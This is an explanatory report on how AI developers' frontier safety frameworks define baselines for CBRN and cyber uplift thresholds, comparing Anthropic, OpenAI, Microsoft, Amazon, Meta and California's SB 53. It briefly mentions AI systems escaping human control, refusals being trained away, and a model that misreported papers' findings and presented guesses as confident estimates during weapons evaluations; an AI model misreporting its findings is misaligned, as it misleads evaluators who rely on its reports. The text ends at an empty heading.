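# What threat actors are assumed to have already: baselines in AI uplift thresholds

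## What an uplift threshold compares a model with

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes which model capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI issued early versions in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. The frameworks address extreme dangers from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, attacks on critical computer systems, and AI systems that act against human intentions. For each danger, the developer sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it must add safeguards. Many of the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on uplift, the increase in someone's ability to cause harm when they add the model to whatever they already have.

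One such threshold comes from an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model reached it if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. Suppose an evaluator gives a biology undergraduate access to the model, and two weeks later experts judge the student's attack plan workable. Whether the model helped significantly depends on what the student would have managed without it. If the student would have had only a library and a search engine, and similar students with only those made no progress, the help was large. If the student already had an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) that led to nearly the same plan, the help was slight. The evaluator cannot tell which is true by reading the new model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum records that Anthropic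 used 2023 as the comparison point for its first assessment of a model, but the threshold's wording does not include that date. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy, and the current version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

The student in this example stands for the threat actor, the person or group assumed to misuse the model. The baseline is the tools, information and help the actor has without the model. Amazon includes a baseline in its threshold, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes as requiring "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. This wording leaves unclear whether the baseline includes other AI models, since a free chatbot is also a publicly available tool. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk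 Relative to Competitors*, thought it might include other developers' models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them working at Amazon, listed internet search, open literature and community forums as examples of publicly available resources in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, and gave their comparison group a traditional search engine.

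### Uplift as a difference between two probabilities

The basic formula has two terms:

uplift = P(success with baseline + model) − P(success with baseline alone)

The comparison is a probabilistic version of the legal "but for" test of causation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies this test to models: would the harm have occurred but for the model? Some frameworks use the term "counterfactual assistance" for help that the actor could not have got from the baseline.

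Suppose an actor with search engines and textbooks has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack, and a new AI model raises that chance to 5%. The uplift is 3 percentage points. Now suppose the baseline also includes an older model, which would have raised the chance to 4.5% without the new one. The new model can do everything the older one could, so the actor's chance with it is still 5%, but the uplift is only half a percentage point. A developer with a threshold of one percentage point would have to add safeguards under the first baseline but not the second, even though the new model and the actor's final chance of carrying out the attack are the same.

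The example also shows the difference between marginal and absolute risk. Williams and colleagues define marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total amount. If 200 such actors tried in a year, we would expect 4 to succeed with search engines alone, 9 with the older model and 10 with the new one. The new model's marginal risk is therefore 6 successes relative to search engines and 1 relative to the older model. Its absolute risk is 10 successes whichever baseline is used.

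Regulators in other industries often cap absolute risk. In US aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An engineer can check a design against that figure without comparing it with other aircraft. AI developers have no comparable figure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so estimates of the total risk are poor, but Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison can be informative even when both underlying probabilities are uncertain. Measuring the increase in risk also makes sense in principle, because terrorists and criminals existed before language models. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold for a risk that AI worsens should usually refer to that increase. For a risk that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, the increase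 and the total are the same.

A single probability also doesn't show how uplift is distributed among novices. Three percentage points of uplift could mean that every novice gains three points, or that three novices in a hundred go from no chance to certain success. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold compares the model with tools available in 2021, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

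### Differences and ratios

Researchers can also divide the two probabilities instead of subtracting them. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose as the main measure the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, so that 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold improvement. A ratio has no units, so researchers can compare a study that measured accuracy with one that timed participants.

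A ratio can mislead when the unaided probability is tiny. Koessler and colleagues argue that increases in risk should be stated in absolute terms, and they note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from one in a million to five in a million has a ratio of 5 but adds only 4 successes per million attempts, while a model that raises it from 20% to 30% has a ratio of 1.5 and adds 100,000. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, so a study built around that figure would flag the first model and overlook the second.

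If the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a useful warning that the model has turned someone incapable into a viable threat. They have a point, since a new class of attacker matters even if each member is unlikely to succeed. But a measured baseline of zero is often the result of a small sample. If none of 30 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and the model's actual improvement on it would then be quite ordinary.

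Subtracting the baseline does not determine how large an increase is too large. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant increase of at least 10% of the scale's full range. Their scales for likelihood of success recorded experts' judgements of written plans, because nobody could ethically carry the plans out. On those scales the minimum increase was ten percentage points, so a rise from 1% to 9% would fall short. But their scenarios all concerned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties (or, in the nuclear case, the transfer of nuclear material), and it is far from obvious that an eight-point increase is tolerable there. The acceptable increase has to depend on the harm at stake, and a developer must argue for it separately.

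### What a baseline has to specify

Before either calculation can begin, someone must describe the baseline in enough detail for another evaluator to reproduce it, which requires at least six decisions.

- The date. A fixed baseline keeps the tools of a named past date however much the world changes afterwards. A moving baseline takes in whatever is available on the day of the assessment.
- The tools. Vaccaro and colleagues count open-source documents, search engines and commodity software. An actor with laboratory equipment or a knowledgeable friend starts from somewhere else.
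- Whether AI is among the tools. A no-AI baseline allows conventional resources only, but the words "search engine" no longer guarantee that, because search engines display AI-written summaries. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study in which people reproduced published research with and without an AI agent, the researchers had to ban such summaries from the no-AI condition and have participants add a suppressing flag to every Google query.
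- Whether access is unlimited. A free account with a daily cap is a weaker resource than a paid one, and a downloadable model is of little use to someone who lacks the hardware to run it.
- Time and money. Gupta and colleagues gave the imagined attacker $7,500 in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios and $75,000 in the nuclear one, where the character was a black-market smuggler. A bigger budget buys equipment and help, and so raises the chance of success without the model.
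- The state of existing models' safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents adds little to the baseline. The same model after someone has trained the refusals away may add a great deal.

The actor's own skill matters as much as any of these. Gupta and colleagues set minimum and maximum levels of training for participants. In biology, participants must have completed at least one college course in a relevant subject, but no major or minor. Many thresholds define the actor's skill less precisely. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets, where the developer does not say whether the user is a novice or an expert.

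Published frameworks seldom specify everything on this list. A review of them, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers don't consistently specify even whether the baseline includes modern AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of capability thresholds that refer to human performance. It also found that organisations define "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND has used the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to bad actors performing harmful tasks. Two developers could therefore both report "no significant uplift" after measuring different things.

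### The argument over open models in 2024

The idea of marginal risk is older than AI. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, as Williams and colleagues note. In AI, much of the idea's popularity comes from a dispute over whether developers should release model weights to the public. A policy brief of December 2023, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), urged people to judge open models relative to closed ones or to pre-existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, several of whom had co-written the brief, then built a method on that advice in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked what additional risk open models pose to society compared with closed models, older technology or some other reference point.

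Researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. Critics replied that the same information was on the internet. Both statements were true, but without an agreed baseline they led to opposite conclusions.

The method has six steps, and Kapoor and colleagues worked through them for software that finds security flaws automatically.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they have. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
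2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, and a free toolkit called Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as layered security and bounties for people who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The team knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. Closed models were hard to police as well, since looking for flaws is often legitimate work.
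5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Defenders could use language models too, for instance to extend the reach of their own fuzzers.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The main assumption was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they concluded the opposite. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open image models could be tuned to depict a particular person, and using the tuned models took much less skill. The marginal risk depends on how useful the older tools in the baseline are to the actor in question, not just on whether they exist.

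Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies were weakest on the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. Four of them, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no adequate evidence. The biological weapons study did not compare its results with information already on the internet, or examine how a lone attacker might proceed without a model. The disinformation study showed that models make text cheaper to produce, but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues expected to be larger. The studies of cloned voices and non-consensual images had partial evidence. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material completed every step.

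These scores measured what the studies had demonstrated. They did not show that the dangers were small. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily a flawed one. They also acknowledged that their method cannot be used to weigh an open release's benefits against its risks, and misses dangers nobody has yet thought of.

The findings date from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and the evidence has changed since. OpenAI later applied its High safeguards for biology and chemistry to the product described in *ChatGPT agent*. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Gupta and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the 2024 literature mostly lacked, with 527 usable sets of participants. Compared with internet search, an unreleased model gave material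 uplift in only one of four domains, the radiological. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 method let the analyst choose the baseline, which could be the world as it stood or a hypothetical alternative, such as releasing the same model only through a controlled service. They were studying openness, so a closed version of the same model was a natural comparison. Developers now assess uplift for every new model, open or closed, and the Frontier Model Forum describes two competing approaches to the baseline among its members. One uses standards fixed at a point in the past, and the other compares the model with whatever the ecosystem already makes possible.

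## Baselines fixed at a past date or without AI

A fixed baseline and a no-AI baseline both exclude newer AI models from the comparison. They give similar results if the fixed year is 2021, when ordinary people had little useful AI, but they diverge over time because a no-AI baseline also includes new non-AI resources, such as a laboratory manual posted online last week. A baseline fixed at 2023 includes that year's chatbots, which a no-AI baseline excludes. Anthropic has used both methods, OpenAI relies mainly on dates, and California has put a no-AI comparison into law.

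### Search engines and textbooks

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. In its announcement, Anthropic compared such models with "non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)". In the policy, Anthropic (2023) used a "non-LLM baseline", meaning one without large language models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is AI but not a language model, so an attacker could have it under the policy's baseline but not under the announcement's.

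Anthropic also wrote that it would measure the increase against "today's baseline level of risk". That baseline could change with the rest of the world, although the wording sounds like one fixed in September 2023. A footnote allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. Anthropic excluded only AI from the baseline, leaving out other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom".

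A model stayed at ASL-2 if its dangerous information added no significant risk beyond what search engines already made possible, or if it knew things that were hard to find elsewhere but was too unreliable to be of much use. Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its best model at the time, fitted the first description and sometimes the second. For models that reached ASL-3, it suggested controlled experiments before release, in which people about as skilled as real attackers would work with or without the model. Anthropic had not yet settled the baseline for the group without the model, and an appendix lists defining it clearly as work still to be done.

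### California's exclusion of public information

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) includes a similar comparison in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible from sources other than foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data. It covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the act, uses the same figures.

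If a model gives a user a recipe that is also in a public library, the exclusion covers it. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot, however many people use it, or a free open-weight model, since that is a foundation model too. The exclusion therefore works as a no-AI baseline. It has no date, so anything people publish in 2026 becomes part of the baseline immediately. The exclusion is harder to apply when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website. A foundation model wrote the text, but the website is not a foundation model, so a developer could argue that the information is now public.

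The exclusion covers only publicly accessible information, so it may not cover a model's help in working out why a user's experiment keeps failing or in picking the one published method that suits the user's equipment. It also does not refer to a threat actor. A fact in an obscure journal is publicly accessible even if no novice would ever find it, but an uplift threshold for novices would count the model's help in finding it.

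The act does not change the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic addresses the act's legal definitions in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI reserves the right to define catastrophic risk differently in its voluntary framework.

### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

That voluntary framework is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background.

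"Unlimited access" strengthens the baseline. A real novice might never have paid for a $40 journal article, but a novice with unlimited access already has it, so a model that summarises the article adds less. On the most natural reading, this novice is not limited by paywalls, subscriptions or daily caps. OpenAI does not define "tools", so it is unclear whether the novice also has a laboratory.

"Counterfactual" assistance excludes whatever the novice could have got from those tools. A model could answer every question in a virology exam correctly and still give no counterfactual assistance if a 2021 search would have turned up the same answers. The examples of counterfactual help in OpenAI's governance framework include successful troubleshooting and detailed information of the kind an expert would give in conversation, which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or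 in manuals.

OpenAI does not say numerically how large an increase counts as "meaningful". The best indication is the harm it associates with the threshold, a significantly higher likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terrorism by non-state actors. The help must also enable the novice to create the weapon, so saving them a few hours of reading would not be enough.

OpenAI uses the same year when it decides which dangers to track. A danger must meet five criteria, one of which is that it is "net new", meaning that nobody can currently cause the outcome with existing tools and resources ("e.g., available as of 2021") and without frontier AI. The comparison takes account of scale, cost and the actor, so a cheap biological attack by a novice could be net new even though some governments could make biological weapons long before 2021.

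The net-new criterion explicitly excludes frontier AI and gives 2021 only as an example of a suitable date. OpenAI makes 2021 part of the definition of its High threshold and does not mention AI, so that baseline is fixed at a past date but is not strictly without AI. Read literally, the tools of 2021 include GPT-3, a language model to which OpenAI was already selling access. This probably makes little difference, because GPT-3 was too unreliable to be much help in a laboratory.

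### Thresholds that do without a baseline

Only some of OpenAI's thresholds specify a comparison:

| Area | Baseline for High | Baseline for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| Cybersecurity | None | None |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Pace of AI progress in 2024, in one of two alternative tests |

OpenAI's Critical thresholds in biology and cybersecurity each describe an ability without comparing it to a baseline. In biology, the model can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The High threshold in cybersecurity is harder to classify. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations. "Existing" implies a comparison with a point in time, but OpenAI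 does not specify which. If attackers have already automated their work with an open-weight model, a new model may have no bottleneck left to remove.

A threshold can work without a baseline if hardly anyone has the ability it describes. In August 2026, OpenAI evaluated Astra, a model it had not yet released, and decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the question was whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal. Answering it did not require an estimate of what hackers could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

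The same approach would fail for novices and known weapons. A good textbook also helps a novice make progress towards a known weapon, so almost any competent model would meet a threshold that required only some help.

OpenAI appears to have kept its wording since April 2025. Its later governance framework repeats the 2021 comparison almost word for word as the second of three risk tiers, and the Astra announcement uses the Critical cyber threshold essentially unchanged. The governance framework also adds a lower tier, for models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and gives no date for this comparison. The two tiers could now conflict because search engines display AI-written answers. A model might offer little advantage over a current search engine, which fits the lower tier, and still give a novice far more help than anything available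 in 2021, which fits the higher one. OpenAI does not explain how it would resolve the conflict, though its practice of assuming the higher level when in doubt suggests it would choose the higher tier.

### How the year 2023 left Anthropic's policy and came back

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, issued in May 2025, uses a 2023 baseline instead of the earlier no-AI one. The main text gives no baseline for the threshold on novices and CBRN weapons, but in an appendix Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". Anthropic assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

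This differed from the original comparison, since ChatGPT and Claude 2 were both online resources in 2023. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it wanted to measure risk "relative to the world in 2023" to find out how much risk the current generations of frontier models were creating. It also admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice. A higher threshold, for state weapons programmes, had no baseline year. Anthropic defined it by whether the model could raise a team's abilities from those of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly those of a world-class, state-backed team.

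In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and removed the baseline year. The new version had one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Both depended on whether a model could "significantly help" certain people, and neither included a baseline. Anthropic left both unchanged in version 3.1 that April.

The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Its threshold for known weapons still has no baseline. Its threshold for novel weapons now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model meets this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy, from start to finish, a weapon that would "otherwise require" recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote to "otherwise", Anthropic gives "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023"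 as an example of the alternative.

Anthropic almost certainly added the footnote in version 3.3, on May 26, 2026. The sentence it belongs to is not in version 3.1. Anthropic's changelog does not mention the footnote, but it lists a revision to the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3, and none of the five changes it lists for version 3.4 concerns weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, also dates the "functionally substitute" wording to version 3.3.

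| Version | In force from | Baseline for novices | Baseline for better-resourced actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No language models | No separate threshold yet |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Online resources of 2023 | None |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | February and April 2026 | None | None |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | None | Best AI models as of 2023, as an example |

The reference to 2023 was therefore absent for about three months, and it now applies to a different actor. Version 2.2 used the year to define what a novice could find online, whereas version 3.4 uses it to define the AI available to a team with, for instance, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Under the current wording of the known-weapons threshold, the baseline could be either a novice with today's open-weight models or a novice with access to a library but no AI.

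### Can anyone still assemble the old toolkit?

A novice in 2021 had search engines that returned lists of links, along with journals, textbooks, patents, instructional videos and online forums. AlphaFold's code became public that July. GPT-3 could write fluent text but often invented facts, and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

The tools available "as of 2023" depend on the month chosen. In January the best widely available chatbot was the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 appeared in March, and Claude 2 and Llama 2 followed in July, so an evaluator who chose January would have a noticeably weaker baseline than one who chose December.

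For biological weapons, the choice among these baselines may not matter much. If Anthropic was right that Claude 2 added little to a search engine, the no-AI, 2021 and 2023 baselines are close together. In the earlier example, an actor's chance of success is 2% with search engines and textbooks and 5% with a new model. If the best chatbot of 2023 would have raised the 2% to 2.2%, the uplift is 3 percentage points against the no-AI baseline and 2.8 against the 2023 one, a difference that would change few decisions.

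But Anthropic's view of Claude 2 rested on early tests, and a 2023 model can do more with 2026 prompting methods and software tools than it could for anyone in 2023. The footnote does not specify whether those methods belong in the baseline, so an evaluator would have to decide.

Only part of the rest of the toolkit is easy to reconstruct. Old books and papers are still available, and Llama 2 can still be downloaded. An evaluator can restrict a search to pages from before 2022, although the search engine will still rank them by today's methods. A model offered only through a company's website can be used only while the company keeps it running, so an outside evaluator may be unable to test it.

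People are the hardest part of a past baseline to reconstruct. A biology undergraduate in 2026 has probably spent years studying with chatbots, so an experiment that takes them away measures a novice who has lost a familiar tool, not a student from 2021. The 2026 student may know more from chatbot tutoring, or may be worse at searching the literature unaided.

A fixed baseline is much easier to use when somebody recorded the relevant quantity at the time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, using the average pace of progress from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that training compute had grown 4.2 times a year, with better algorithms adding a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a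 factor of 3, for a total of about 35 times a year. A model would reach the threshold if it caused two years of such progress in one, a factor of 35 × 35, or very roughly 1,000. The estimate is rough, but anyone can check the inputs, whereas nobody kept a comparable record of how often novices in 2023 could have made a biological weapon.

Anthropic has since dropped the fixed dates here too. Version 3.1 introduced a no-AI baseline, comparing progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has observed without such contributions. Anthropic explained that AI tools might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It would not count this as crossing the threshold, although it would qualify under a purely hypothetical baseline.

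### The Mythos 5.1 decision

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the new novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, to Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, repeats the threshold's wording but leaves out the 2023 footnote.

No test compared a team using Mythos 5.1 with a similar team using the best models of 2023. Anthropic mostly compared Mythos 5.1 with human experts and its own recent models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Four parts of the evidence come closest to a baseline.

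- Expert ratings. Specialists used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The bottom of this scale is a no-AI baseline, much like the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy.
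- A planning exercise. Five teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only generalists. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell whose plans were whose. Every team had the model. Seven of the nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without it, which is an opinion about the counterfactual, not a measurement of it.
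- Designing RNA sequences. The model competed with the recorded results of 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. It matched the top performers. A record that begins in 2018 is the sort of evidence that a fixed baseline needs, but Anthropic does not separate the results by year or describe which AI tools the participants had.
- Predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic's benchmark was the score of ESM-2, an AI model for proteins that Meta released in 2022, and Mythos 5.1 beat it. This is a comparison with AI from before the end of 2023, but apparently by coincidence. Anthropic does not connect it to the footnote, and it tests one narrow skill.

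The 2023 baseline therefore played no visible part in the decision. The threshold has two conditions: a well-resourced team using the model must be able to do the whole job without a world-leading specialist, and the same team must need one if it has only 2023's AI. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 failed the first condition, which made the second irrelevant. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the findings of papers, and gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses.

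The footnote will matter when a model can replace the specialist. If an earlier model already could, a developer using today's tools as the baseline could argue that the team would not "otherwise" need to recruit anyone, so the new model had not met the threshold. Anthropic's example of a world with only 2023's AI rules out that argument.

Anthropic ran new tests for the known-weapons threshold. On virology questions that include images, for instance, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged about 0.22. Anthropic took the results as support for its view that the model may have crossed the threshold, but a comparison with experts does not show how much the model adds to what a novice already has. Anthropic also reasoned that Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than earlier models that it had, as a precaution, already treated as having crossed the threshold, and it applied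 the corresponding safeguards again. That precaution makes sense, and it meant Anthropic did not have to determine the novice's baseline.

The change from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" probably affected Anthropic's decisions more than the footnote did. Anthropic called that revision a clarification, according to ConductAtlas. Yet when it assessed Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and still placed it below CB-2. Under version 3.1, significant help to a moderately resourced team with expert backing could have been enough for CB-2 if the weapon threatened far more damage than COVID-19. The new version lowered the required damage to roughly the level of COVID-19 but raised the required ability from helping experts to replacing the best of them.

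Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short, but they criticised the evidence. They said too much of it depended on the subjective ratings of a few experts, with only three for chemical weapons. They estimated that the human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, so Anthropic may have underestimated what the model could do. They also objected that no third party had checked the chemical and biological conclusions, although outside testers had examined the model's ability to automate AI research. They did not mention the lack of a comparison with 2023. If experts disagree as widely as the three chemists did, a comparison group using old models would need many more participants to show a difference.

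## Baselines that include whatever tools exist today

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind set their weapons thresholds by comparing a model with the tools that exist when they assess it, rather than those of a past year. Their baselines therefore grow as people publish new manuals or write better software. They differ on whether the baseline also grows when someone releases a new AI model. Microsoft counts open-weight models, and Amazon leaves the question open. Meta appears to have counted rival models in 2025, but its 2026 framework mostly excludes them, and Google DeepMind now excludes them too.

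### Microsoft counts open-weight models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. Microsoft first runs general benchmarks, for example of scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough, evaluators try to draw out its most dangerous abilities. They then consider how much harm these could do in the world, taking into account the help the model gives beyond "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models".

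None of the other three companies includes AI in the baseline as plainly as Microsoft does. Microsoft's word "including" suggests that open-weight models are only an example, so a rival's closed chatbot probably counts as a tool too. Microsoft does not confirm this or say whether evaluators should assume that the actor has trained away an open-weight model's refusals.

Microsoft's table of thresholds is less clear about the baseline. In the CBRN category, a model is high-risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with, for instance, a scientific or technical education who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon. If a free open-weight model could already coach such a person almost as well as a new model, Microsoft could use it as the baseline, rate the new model medium, and release it under its ordinary rules for AI. If the baseline were a search engine, the new model would be high-risk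 and Microsoft would have to add safeguards before releasing it. Microsoft writes that factors outside the model "may" inform the rating, which would let evaluators defend either answer.

The word "currently" makes the date of the assessment important. Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment if a deployed model's risks change materially, for instance because customers can now fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). If better open-weight models have come out since the first assessment, the model could get a lower rating even though it has become easier to misuse.

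Microsoft kept this baseline when it revised the framework in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) quoted nearly the same words from the first version.

### Amazon does not define "existing tools"

Amazon describes its CBRN threshold as uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". It uses the same baseline for cyberattacks and assumes an actor with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. To cross the cyberattack threshold, a model must enable this person to discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks that exploit them.

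The word "other" is a reason to count rival AI models in the baseline. It implies that Amazon's model will itself be a publicly available tool, and the tools most like it are other companies' chatbots. The example of internet search suggests a baseline without them, as does the search-engine comparison group in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. Amazon's description of uplift studies doesn't settle the question, because it again mentions only internet search and "existing tools/technology".

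If the baseline includes chatbots, each model Amazon sells to the public becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Each new model could then add slightly less than "material" uplift and stay below the threshold, even if the tenth were far more dangerous than the first. Amazon could avoid this by comparing every model with search alone, but its wording doesn't require this.

Amazon's framework has no date. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* quoted the framework's CBRN threshold and grouped Amazon with Meta as companies that compare models with what is currently available.

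### How a second model could defeat Meta's 2025 test

Meta's first framework, which it has since replaced, had a stricter causal test. Meta (2025) listed catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and then described threat scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, small cells of such people consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta would test whether a model had the abilities that each scenario depends on, and place it in one of three tiers:

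- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta could not sufficiently reduce the risk. Meta would stop developing it.
- High: the model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release it.
- Moderate: the model gives no significant uplift. Meta could release it.

A model was critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

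Suppose Meta's model and a rival's can each guide a small cell through the same protocols. Without Meta's model, the cell would use the rival's and the scenario would still occur, so Meta's model would not be critical. The rival could conclude the same about its own model, even though the cell would fail if neither existed. This is a familiar weakness of the legal "but for" test. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the test implies that neither caused the damage, because removing just one would not have saved the house.

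Meta's test could still have caught the first model to gain a dangerous ability, if Meta assessed it before a rival released an equally capable one. Even after such a release, the cell might have needed Meta's model if the rival's reliably refused to discuss weapons or was available only to a few vetted customers.

Meta could in principle have put a model that was not unique in the High tier, but its definitions made that uncertain. High covered models that did not enable a scenario, so a model that did enable one fitted neither High nor Critical if a rival's model also enabled it. Meta would presumably have called it High if the uplift was significant. But Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that could use "existing AI models". If the control group had the rival's model, both groups would do about equally well, and Meta could conclude that its own model gave no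 significant uplift and release it as Moderate.

Meta could even have removed the outcome from its framework because of the rival's model. The framework covered only "net new" outcomes, those that the same kind of actor could not already bring about, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and resources. The Frontier Model Forum understood those resources to include other frontier models. On that reading, the spread of biological weapons to novices would no longer be net new once a rival's chatbot made it possible, and Meta had reserved the right to remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria.

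The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asked whether a model would still count as unique if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. Meta's text partly answers the question about experts, because each outcome involves a particular kind of actor. An expert's ability to make a weapon does not help a novice who cannot recruit the expert. In cybersecurity, however, Meta included people for hire in the baseline. Its scenarios involved attacks that were much cheaper than black-market services, or that took little time.

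### What Meta changed in 2026

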